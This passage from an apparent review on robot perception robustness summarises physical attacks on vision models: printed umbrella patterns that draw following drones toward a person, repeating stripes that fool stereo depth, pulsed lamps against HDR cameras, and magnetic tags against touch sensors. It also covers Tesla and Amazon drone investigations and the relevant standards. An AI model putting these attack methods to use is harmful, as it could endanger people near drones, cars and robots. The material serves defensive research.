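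Yin and Zhang made the attack adaptive by optimising new patches using the fine-tuned encoder's gradients. But these patches, like those used in training, were optimised to capture the model's attention. They also tested patches from other published attacks, with failure rates of about 25 per cent, but describe re-optimising only their own. Testing a patch optimised against the defended model to cause wrong movements in some other way would show whether the protection extends further.

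They then ran 2,000 trials on a PiPER tabletop arm, 100 for each combination of five tasks and four conditions. The original model succeeded in 71.6 per cent of trials without a patch and 23.0 per cent with one. With the patch present, EDPA-AF raised success to 40.6 per cent and VLAGuard's fine-tuning raised it to 67.4 per cent. On the hardest task, stacking cubes, the patch reduced success from 66 to 14 per cent, and the fine-tuning raised it to 61 per cent. With 500 trials per condition, chance could explain the 4-point gap between the fine-tuned model with a patch and the original model without one.

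The physical trials did not test the fine-tuned model without a patch, so its loss of performance in ordinary work has been measured only in the simulator. The defence also cannot recover an object that the arm completely hides from the camera. Yin and Zhang report such failures and suggest adding other views or sensors.

Yin and Zhang present the method as suitable for small onboard computers, but they ran the physical trials on a desktop RTX 4090. Although the method adds no computation, OpenVLA would still need quantising to fit on an 8 GB Jetson, and they did not test a quantised version. Song and colleagues found losses at low precision, so the quantised model would need its own test under attack.

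## Physical tests on commercial drones, cameras and cars

In laboratory tests, researchers usually choose the network, tracker and controller themselves. A commercial product combines these with camera processing and safety checks that the manufacturer rarely describes. Testing the product shows whether an attack still works against the complete system. Recent results differ widely. A printed umbrella drew three consumer drones towards a person, while published attacks on traffic signs worked against some functions of commercial systems but not in general.

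### A printed umbrella and a following drone

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person at a set distance. The attacker is the person being followed, who opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and needs no access to the drone.

Most of these drones infer distance from the size of the person in the picture. As Xie and colleagues explain, a tracking network draws a box around the person, and the controller flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A person of height *H* at distance *Z* is *fH*/*Z* pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the drone starts at distance *Z*₀ and the network then boxes only a fraction *r* of the person's height, the box regains its original size at

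*Z* = *rZ*₀

If the network consistently draws its box around only half the person, feedback control moves the drone from 12 metres away to 6.

Xie and colleagues first tested their patterns on recorded video, with no drone in flight. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of four tracking networks and measured how much the box around the tracked person shrank. Their score averages success over a range of required shrinkages, so a pattern that always halves the box scores about 50 per cent. Patterns designed to shrink the box further as the drone approached averaged 53.6 per cent, against 36.0 per cent for a photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella. When both the person and the place were new, the averages fell to 34.0 and 12.6 per cent.

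The team then built a research drone, which an operator carried towards the attacker by hand instead of letting it fly. Each run started from one of seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and ended when the box regained its original size. Of the six umbrellas, only the two with progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre, and they did so from all seven distances.

Almost every umbrella also scored 100 per cent for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, and within 6 metres, the range of a known projector attack on drone cameras. Those scores are less informative, because several of the starting distances were already within 9 metres. Carrying the drone leaves out the effects of wind, momentum and any automatic collision avoidance. The tests also used the same person and place as the videos from which the patterns were computed.

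The third set of tests used three commercial drones in free flight, with ten flights each. The attacker knew nothing about their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro began 12 metres away, while the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 follow at about 2 metres, their factory setting. The table adds 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Drone and distance reached | Successes | 95% interval |
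|---|---|---|
| Research drone carried by hand, 0.5 m, either progressive pattern | 7 of 7 | 59–100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 9 m | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 6 m | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, 0.5 m | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| DJI Neo, 0.5 m | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| HoverAir X1, 0.5 m | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

A screen recording from the DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller supports the proposed mechanism. The tracking box locked onto a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flew forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5.

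The Mini 4 Pro's result of zero does not prove that it is safer than the two lighter drones, because no two drones started from the same distance. To come within half a metre of a person after starting 12 metres away, its network would have to draw a box only about a twenty-fourth of the person's height. From 2 metres, a box a quarter of the person's height is enough. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones also lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on the tracker's output, and so chase the "shrunken" person at speed. The flights cannot separate the effect of these checks from the effect of starting distance.

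### How much ten flights can establish

The intervals in the table use the Clopper–Pearson method. For *k* successes in *n* flights, the lower limit is the true success rate at which *k* or more successes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. When an attack never succeeds, the upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

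which gives 31 per cent for ten flights. An attack that works on nearly a third of occasions could therefore fail ten times in a row.

Ten flights are enough to show that a danger exists, because six near-collisions with the Neo cannot be due to chance if the drone normally keeps 2 metres away. But that sample is too small to rank products, since two drones with the same true rate could easily have six and eight successes by chance. Estimating a rate near 60 per cent to within 10 points either way would take about 90 flights.

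The intervals also cover only chance variation between similar flights, not differences in weather, clothing or backgrounds, or a software update that changes the tracker. A plain umbrella would have been a useful control, because covering part of a person might itself shrink the box. Xie and colleagues observed that an ordinary umbrella mostly did not disrupt trackers in recorded video, but they include no rate for one in their table of product results.

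### Why only one umbrella worked on the products

The umbrella that fooled all three drones carried a pattern computed using MixFormer, a transformer-based tracking network. The pattern looked roughly like a standing person. Umbrellas with patterns computed using convolutional trackers failed.

A likely reason is that any person-tracker searches for a region that resembles a person, so a small human figure gives many networks a plausible but smaller match. The other patterns contained detail that suited one network's weights. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that attacks computed on transformers transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks. The successful umbrella had a human shape and was computed on a transformer, so the flights do not show which mattered more.

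Transfer scores in software were consistent with these results. On recorded video, the human-shaped pattern averaged 18.2 per cent against networks it was not designed for, the best of any pattern. Patterns with the progressive design averaged 4.0 per cent, although they were the most effective when the attacker knew the network. Xie and colleagues treated the progressive design as a white-box method and did not set out to test it on the products.

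The 18.2 per cent score may understate the risk to an unknown tracker because it averages over demanding levels of shrinkage. The box needs to lose only a quarter of its height to bring a drone from 12 metres away to within 9 metres.

Xie and colleagues also tested PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether a tracked object's boxes change consistently over time. On recorded video, it detected 60.7 per cent of ordinary attacks but only 2.8 per cent of adaptive ones. It raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of normal tracking. Testing without an adaptive attacker would have greatly overstated the defence's usefulness. The team reported the vulnerability to the drones' manufacturers before publishing.

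### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Many robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures its horizontal shift, called the disparity *d*. The distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

where *B* is the separation of the lenses. If *fB* is 84 metre-pixels, an obstacle with a disparity of 12 pixels is 7 metres away.

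To find the disparity, the software compares a small area in the left image with candidate areas in the right image and gives each a matching cost *C*. The lowest cost wins. On a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels, as *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out, many candidates cost almost the same:

*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*) for any whole number *n*

When stripes repeat every 4 pixels, stereo matching can confuse the true disparity of 12 pixels with 8 or 16. Choosing 8 puts the obstacle at 10.5 metres instead of 7, and choosing 16 puts it at 5.25. A 4-pixel mistake therefore produces a larger distance error when it makes the obstacle seem farther away.

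*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) traces the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and calibrate the two images. When several matches are nearly tied, small differences from these steps can determine which one the system picks. The researchers used simple repeating patterns, without adversarial machine learning, to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. They tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

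The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed that the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour, but only in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second.

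Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the error can also occur naturally, without an attacker, and the university gives the stripes of a fence as an example. A ground robot beside railings could therefore brake without cause or, worse, judge the railings to be farther away than they are. The University of Florida (2026) also describes work by Rampazzi's group suggesting that thermal cameras, too, may be much less reliable for obstacle avoidance than engineers have assumed.

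*DoubleStar* (2021) had earlier exploited the same lack of scene understanding. It used bright lights to make stereo software match two separate light sources as if they were one object, which produced a false obstacle nearby.

Repetition does not fool every system. In *DepthVanish*, the estimated distance to a plain repeated patch was 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres. A network may use the area around a patch to find the right match. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between nine stereo models, while patterns built from simple visual structures transferred better. An attacker who cannot inspect a camera's software would probably do better with a simple pattern, as with the human-shaped umbrella.

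Existing defences did not stop the attack in tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, who propose using the similarity scores that matching already produces to detect and suppress false depths. These scores can help identify a repeating pattern because it has several almost equally good matches, whereas an ordinary textured surface usually has one clearly best match.

According to the university, the team changed classical algorithms so that they recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong depth, and modified the neural networks separately. The team tested the changes in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The university's account gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or computing time, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The false-alarm rate matters most for a robot that works among fences, shelving and tiled floors.

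### Traffic signs that cars remember

Tests on cars show that a published attack will not necessarily work on a commercial product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. The attacks either hide a real sign from the system or make it report a sign that is not there. Some succeeded against certain functions of these systems but did not generalise, so the products were harder to fool overall than tests on academic networks had suggested.

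One likely explanation is what the study calls spatial memorisation, a design it describes as common in commercial systems. Once the car recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it reaches the sign's position, even if the camera stops detecting the sign.

A simple model shows why this hinders hiding attacks. Suppose an attack hides a sign in each frame with probability *p*, independently of other frames. A car without memory misses the sign in a share *p* of frames, but one with memory misses it altogether only if the attack works in all *n* frames, which has probability *pⁿ*. An attack that works in 95 per cent of frames would hide the sign throughout a 100-frame approach only 0.6 per cent of the time.

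Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. If an attack makes the system see a false sign in 5 per cent of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of at least one false detection in 100 frames is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The car may then keep the false sign in memory. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so both figures exaggerate the effect of memory, but not its direction. A score that averages over separate frames therefore overstates the danger from hiding attacks and understates the danger from false signs.

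Memory is probably only part of the explanation. Researchers developed the attacks on academic networks, so some may also have failed to transfer to the cars' unknown networks. Xie and colleagues warn that undisclosed details of commercial systems can greatly weaken effects seen in academic prototypes.

How well memory protects a car also depends on the car's speed. At 8 kilometres per hour, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. At 30 frames per second, its camera captures about 400 frames in that time, giving the car many chances to record the sign in memory. At 50 kilometres per hour, the camera would capture about 65 frames, which could make the sign easier to hide, although motion blur might spoil the attacker's pattern.

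The study is good evidence that an attack's success against an academic network, or against one commercial function, does not carry over to products in general. It does not show that a given car resists a given attack.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture that keeps both bright and dark areas visible. Merging works properly only if the light stays steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsed lamp to change the light between exposures. The attacker needed a line of sight to the camera, but no access to it or knowledge of its software.

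The team tested eight camera platforms, including a phone, security cameras and a driver-assistance device. They also used steady light of the same brightness as the pulsed light, and light that flashed at random frequencies, to separate the effect of pulsing from ordinary glare. Some cameras produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast only in parts of the image. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light.

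The clearest result came from a Wyze security camera. Steady light raised the median brightness of its picture from 11 units to 68, and randomly flashing light raised it to 82, but pulsed light lowered it to 9. The camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in the dark, in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the ten with steady light or the ten with random flashing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the switch-on rate is 69 to 100 per cent for ten out of ten and 0 to 31 per cent for zero out of ten. Ten trials of each kind are enough here because the effect is large and the controls are good.

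A camera with no HDR merging still lost at least half its picture brightness in 27 to 30 per cent of frames, so bright pulses also disturb parts of camera processing other than HDR merging. Drops of 80 per cent or more were much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone and the Wyze.

Domeke and colleagues then placed the lamp 3 metres in front of a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path, which turned red when an object stood in the way. Under the pulsed light, it displayed neither a green nor a red path. In 23 per cent of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. These observations do not show which part of the software failed or what a moving car would have done.

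Ambient light greatly weakens the attack. In simulation, the strongest lamp darkened the picture by 80 per cent at night but changed it by only 3.5 per cent in daylight. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60 units in darkness to 6 in a dimly lit room. The attack therefore mainly threatens robots that work at night.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging and discards one that is inconsistent with the others. In a simulated night-time test, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, with no false alarms, and reduced the median error in brightness from 60 to 13 per cent. The large sample makes the detection rate precise, but only for one artificial situation in which the corruption always affected the longest of three exposures. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a robot moving at one metre per second travels 11 centimetres.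 Commercial cameras do not give outsiders access to the separate exposures, so a robot builder would need the manufacturer's help to add this defence.

### Magnets and touch sensors

A robot hand uses touch to decide how hard to grip. In a magnetic touch sensor, pressure moves a magnet embedded in soft rubber, and several magnetometers below measure the change in its field. Sensor makers cancel outside magnetic fields by subtracting neighbouring magnetometers' readings from each other, which assumes that an outside field is nearly the same at each.

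The assumption fails at close range because a magnet's field weakens with the cube of distance. If two magnetometers are 2 millimetres apart, their readings differ by about 6 per cent when the magnet is 100 millimetres from the nearer one, and by 64 per cent when it is 5 millimetres away. At 5 millimetres, subtracting one reading from the other leaves a large false signal.

*PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this flaw to mislead commercial sensors. The attacker knew the sensor model and had brief access to the object the robot would handle, but not to the robot. A thin magnetic tag hidden under a label on the object created false force readings. Depending on the tag, a robot arm either lifted a paper box before gripping it firmly and dropped it, or squeezed the box until it was damaged. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when the grasp was within 8 millimetres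 of the intended position.

Without a tag, the arm completed all 20 grasps, so the failures were not just ordinary grasping errors. The sensor was a commercial product, but the team adapted the gripping software from open-source code, and a manufacturer's own controller might respond differently. Zhang and colleagues propose checking touch readings against other sensors, which could show, for example, that the motor is meeting no resistance when the touch sensor indicates a firm grip.

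Other attacks on touch sensors use electromagnetic interference. *GhostTac* (2026) reports controlling the readings of commercial sensors without touching them. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) made a fingertip sensor report a force as more than nine times its actual size, with its direction off by 65 degrees.

### What product tests add, and what closed products hide

Software tests usually cover only the steps from a finished image to a network's output, so they would have missed the cars' memory for signs, the merging of exposures and the controller that moves a drone closer when the tracking box shrinks. These parts changed the outcome. Memory probably protected some cars from attacks that hid signs, while the drones' distance control turned a tracking error into a near-collision. A robot maker therefore cannot treat a software score as an upper or lower limit on the risk.

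Failed attacks on closed products are hard to interpret. An outsider cannot compute gradients on a sealed network, so a failure may mean that the network is robust, that the pattern did not transfer, or that another component corrected the error. Researchers could rule out some of these explanations in a laboratory by attacking the network directly, but only the manufacturer can do this with a closed product.

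These tests also don't show whether compression makes a robot easier to fool. None of them compares a product's network with a full-precision version, and the bit-width used in a consumer drone or car is rarely public. The drones' behaviour is consistent with the finding from software tests that strong, visible patterns still work after quantisation, but the drones would behave the same way if their trackers ran at full precision.

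A result for a commercial product may also stop holding after a software update. Xie and colleagues named the drone models they tested, so others can check whether a later version still follows the umbrella. Such a check would need many more than ten flights. If the attack failed in all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 flights without a success.

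## Accidents and investigations of robots in service

Accident records show how sensors fail in ordinary use, rather than under disturbances chosen by researchers. They also cover the whole system, including software updates and, in a car, the driver. Two US investigations show this in some detail. One concerns Tesla cars that crashed in poor visibility, and the other concerns two Amazon delivery drones whose motors stopped in mid-air.

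### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) on 17 October 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA had reports of four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and an injury was reported in another.

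NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine such crashes as of March 2026, two of them from Tesla's own records. Tesla had begun moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA is mainly investigating whether FSD can detect when its cameras are impaired and alert the driver in time. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

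Missing a vehicle is more dangerous when the software does not detect that its cameras are impaired. Suppose there is a vehicle ahead half the time, and a detector finds it 99 per cent of the time in clear air but 30 per cent of the time in glare. If the detector never reports a vehicle that isn't there, an output of "no vehicle" is wrong 1 per cent of the time in clear air and 41 per cent of the time in glare. The output is the same in both cases, so the car needs a separate estimate of visibility to determine how reliable it is. Benchmarks of simulated weather usually score only the detections, so they would not reveal a failure to warn of poor visibility.

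The warning also has to come early. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, a warning triggered by the sight of that car comes too late, so the software has to react to the fog itself.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", which it says eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means using the sensor's RAW values, it could recover detail that an image processor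 discards, but not detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum value.

### The investigation in late 2026

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. Chakraborty, citing Reuters, adds that NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible link. NHTSA (2026) wrote in its opening summary that it would assess whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond.

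In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would measure robustness much more directly than a count of crashes.

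In the letter, NHTSA also requests the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers found or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed the deadline for all or part of eight answers until 23 September. These included the crash-by-crash data and the "Radar Saves Us" material. Answers about warning times and detection distances were still due on 12 August. NHTSA appears not to have announced a recall or an end to the investigation since then. It has raised concerns about the system but has not found it defective.

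The case is strong evidence that poor visibility can cause both a camera system and its warning to fail in service. It does not show whether compression contributed, because NHTSA's March summary does not cover the numerical precision of Tesla's networks.

### Two delivery drones that lost power in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was returning to its landing pad at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all six propellers at a height of 66 metres and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, draws on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). False lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software shut down the propellers. According to the NTSB, a software update had made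 the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

DroneDJ (2025), which draws on the same Bloomberg report, describes the change as an increase in the lidar's sensitivity. Amazon has not published how the lidar works, but greater sensitivity could plausibly produce a false landing in the following way. A lidar measures height from the time *t* that a laser pulse takes to return:

height = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light

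A lidar receives an echo from ground 66 metres below after 440 nanoseconds, and one from a raindrop half a metre below after about 3 nanoseconds. The raindrop's echo is usually weak, so software can ignore it by accepting only echoes above a threshold. A lower threshold helps the lidar detect dark ground but also lets in more false echoes. If the threshold is lowered from five standard deviations to four, Gaussian electronic noise causes false readings about 110 times as often.

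Published accounts of the Amazon MK30 drone crashes differ about the rain. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, gives the official probable cause. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes the weather finding in the NTSB's final report. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI incident database entry, contains an AI-generated summary.

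| Account | Cause | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| RecallCheck, from the NTSB's record | Improper altitude indication from a recent software update | Not mentioned |
| Claims Journal, from NTSB documents | False lidar readings after a software update | Light rain confused the lidar |
| FLYING, on the NTSB's final report | Incorrect altitude indications during a test of new software | None in the area that day |
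| OECD, in AI-generated text | "AI malfunction" | Lidar readings mistook rain for the ground |

The altitude error and the software update are therefore well supported, but the role of rain is disputed. A weather station might have missed a light local shower, which could reconcile the accounts, but nothing published confirms this. Amazon said in early 2025 that dust at its Phoenix-area site could also, in extremely rare cases, cause inaccurate altitude data.

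### The missing landing switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two "squat switches", metal prongs under the drone that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

Suppose the lidar always reports "ground" in certain weather. If it decides alone, it is certain to confirm a landing wrongly. With such a vote, the error also requires at least one of the two switches to be stuck in the pressed position. If each switch independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck, the probability of the error is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2 per cent.

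A second lidar of the same type might not have helped as much as a switch. Two drones with the same design made the same error within four minutes, so two identical lidars on one drone could also have produced the same false reading. A switch responds to contact instead of light, so rain or dust in the air is less likely to cause the same error.

Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that another system would have prevented the crashes. The company said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. It also said it now used several sensor inputs so that one incorrect lidar reading could not cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025.

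None of these accounts identifies a neural network as part of the failure, except perhaps the OECD's, which refers vaguely to AI. Software can calculate height from a lidar echo and compare it with a threshold without using a neural network. The crashes are therefore not evidence about the robustness of neural networks, compressed or not.

The crashes show how a false reading can cause an accident in any robot. A person-following drone can correct one bad position estimate in the next frame, but a drone that stops its propellers at 66 metres hits the ground in about four seconds. Actions that a robot cannot undo therefore need stronger confirmation than a steering correction. The crashes also show that a software update can change a sensor's tolerance to noise even when the hardware stays the same, so engineers need to repeat noise tests after an update.

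### Attacks outside research

Neither investigation has reported a deliberate attack. This is weak evidence about how common attacks are, because both examined other causes, and accident records could easily omit an attack on perception.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers airborne particles and "light sources" that prevent the system from classifying objects properly. Both low sun and a lamp deliberately aimed at the camera would fit this definition. For each crash, NHTSA asks Tesla for details including the location, software version, alerts and speed at impact. It does not ask about tampering or unusual patterns in the scene, though it also requests video, which might show them.

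After an accident, evidence of what caused a perception error exists only if the robot saved it. A printed patch would be visible in a stored camera frame, but a faint digital alteration could disappear when the robot compresses its video. A robot that stores only its detector's output keeps no evidence of why that output was wrong. Its log might record "no obstacle" whether the cause was glare, an attack or an ordinary detection error.

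Manufacturers usually hold the most detailed records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which, according to Tesla's data, driver assistance was engaged. The published data is redacted, so outsiders would struggle to establish what the cameras captured.

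### What incident counts and injury rates leave out

The NTSB does not investigate every failure. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone cut an internet cable while taking off from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB considered the event too minor. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that a year later, another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage in Michigan, then became entangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating, and by late November the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate. Thin cables are hard for cameras to detect, but neither report establishes that perception failed, since the drones might have detected the cables and failed to avoid them.

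Counting incidents in a database does not solve this problem. Anyone counting perception failures from the OECD's summary would record the Pendleton crashes as an AI malfunction, but the NTSB found that the probable cause was an altitude error from a software update.

Injury rates for a whole fleet have a different limitation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers. This is useful for judging the service as a whole, but many things besides perception affect it. A simple model of the rate is

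*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ*h*ₖ + *R*₀

where *w*ₖ is the share of miles driven in condition *k* (such as fog), *e*ₖ is the number of perception errors per mile in that condition, and *h*ₖ is the chance that an error leads to an injury crash. *R*₀ covers crashes with other causes, such as another driver hitting a stationary taxi. A company can lower *R* by improving perception, but also by driving more slowly or keeping its cars out of fog.

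Rare conditions also have little effect on the overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles in clear air and ten in dense fog, and drives 1 per cent of its miles in fog. Its overall rate is 1.09 per million miles. Cutting the rate in fog by 90 per cent, to match clear air, would lower the overall rate only to 1.00. Two otherwise identical fleets would each need to drive about two billion miles for a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

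The quality of published fleet statistics is also disputed. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a Reuters investigation and argues that Tesla appears to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety figures. The office also criticises gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

A crash rate for glare or fog would require both the number of crashes and the distance driven in those conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage by month, driving mode and vehicle model. Those figures would not show how many miles FSD drove in sun glare.

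## What standards, laws and surveys ask testers to show

Most existing standards and laws require a method or a documented argument, and let the maker decide what score is good enough. They could instead require figures before sale, such as the warning times and detection distances that NHTSA requested from Tesla only after cars had crashed.

### Standards for networks, cars and industrial trucks

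The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards, which become binding only when a law or contract refers to them. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) sorts test methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. The tester first defines a domain, such as every image within two grey levels of a given photograph, and then tries to prove a property for the whole domain, such as stability, meaning that the network's answer does not change.

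The tester also chooses the size of the domain. One maker could prove stability against changes of one grey level and another against changes of eight, and both would have followed the standard. Neither proof would cover a printed patch, and either might not hold after quantisation.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that cannot see past low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these hazards, then try to reduce the risk from both known and undiscovered scenarios. The manufacturer sets and justifies its own limit for acceptable risk. If that limit is one dangerous failure per million kilometres, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets it, by driving alone, takes about 3 million kilometres without such a failure. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, which carmakers handle under a separate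 cybersecurity standard. An analysis could therefore cover glare from the sun but omit the same glare from an attacker's lamp.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. The maker builds an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety requirement to evidence from data, training, testing and monitoring after release. Neither document covers warehouse robots, but their makers can use the methods.

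ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, has a pass-or-fail test. The truck must detect cylinders that represent parts of a human body, and its detection system must reach a reliability level that allows fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. That figure counts only component faults, so it excludes cases where a network misses a person while every component works properly.

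The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, an adversarial patch on a warehouse shelf is an evasion attack. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary and discusses the limits of adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

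No US federal law sets a general robustness requirement for learned perception. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The automatic emergency braking standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 includes pass-or-fail track tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness, but no tests in fog or with adversarial patterns.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems need an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Makers must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings, and makers may use backups to achieve this. The systems must also resist third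 parties who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article doesn't set a minimum score or specify a test.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the law treats accidental causes of failure under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity. If the stripes of a fence make a stereo camera misjudge a distance, the maker has a robustness problem, but the same failure is a cybersecurity problem if somebody causes it by projecting similar stripes onto a wall. A maker therefore has to consider both causes, even where one repair would fix both.

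Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act regulates whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly studies models. A robot with a fragile network might still comply if it has a dependable backup sensor, and a robust network might not be enough for a robot with poor camera processing. The Act also does not define "consistent" performance, so it is unclear how much accuracy may change after a software update.

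### Which EU rules apply to robots, and when

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 of the AI Act and narrowed the range of products the article covers directly. It moved machinery, which includes many robots, such as warehouse robots, to Section B of Annex I, where Article 15 does not apply directly. Cars and aircraft, including drones, were already in Section B. Article 15 can still apply directly to a surgical robot, because medical devices remain in Section A.

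For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the law empowers it to adopt. The dates below are current as of December 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, which a security robot might perform |
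| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts on high-risk AI in machinery |

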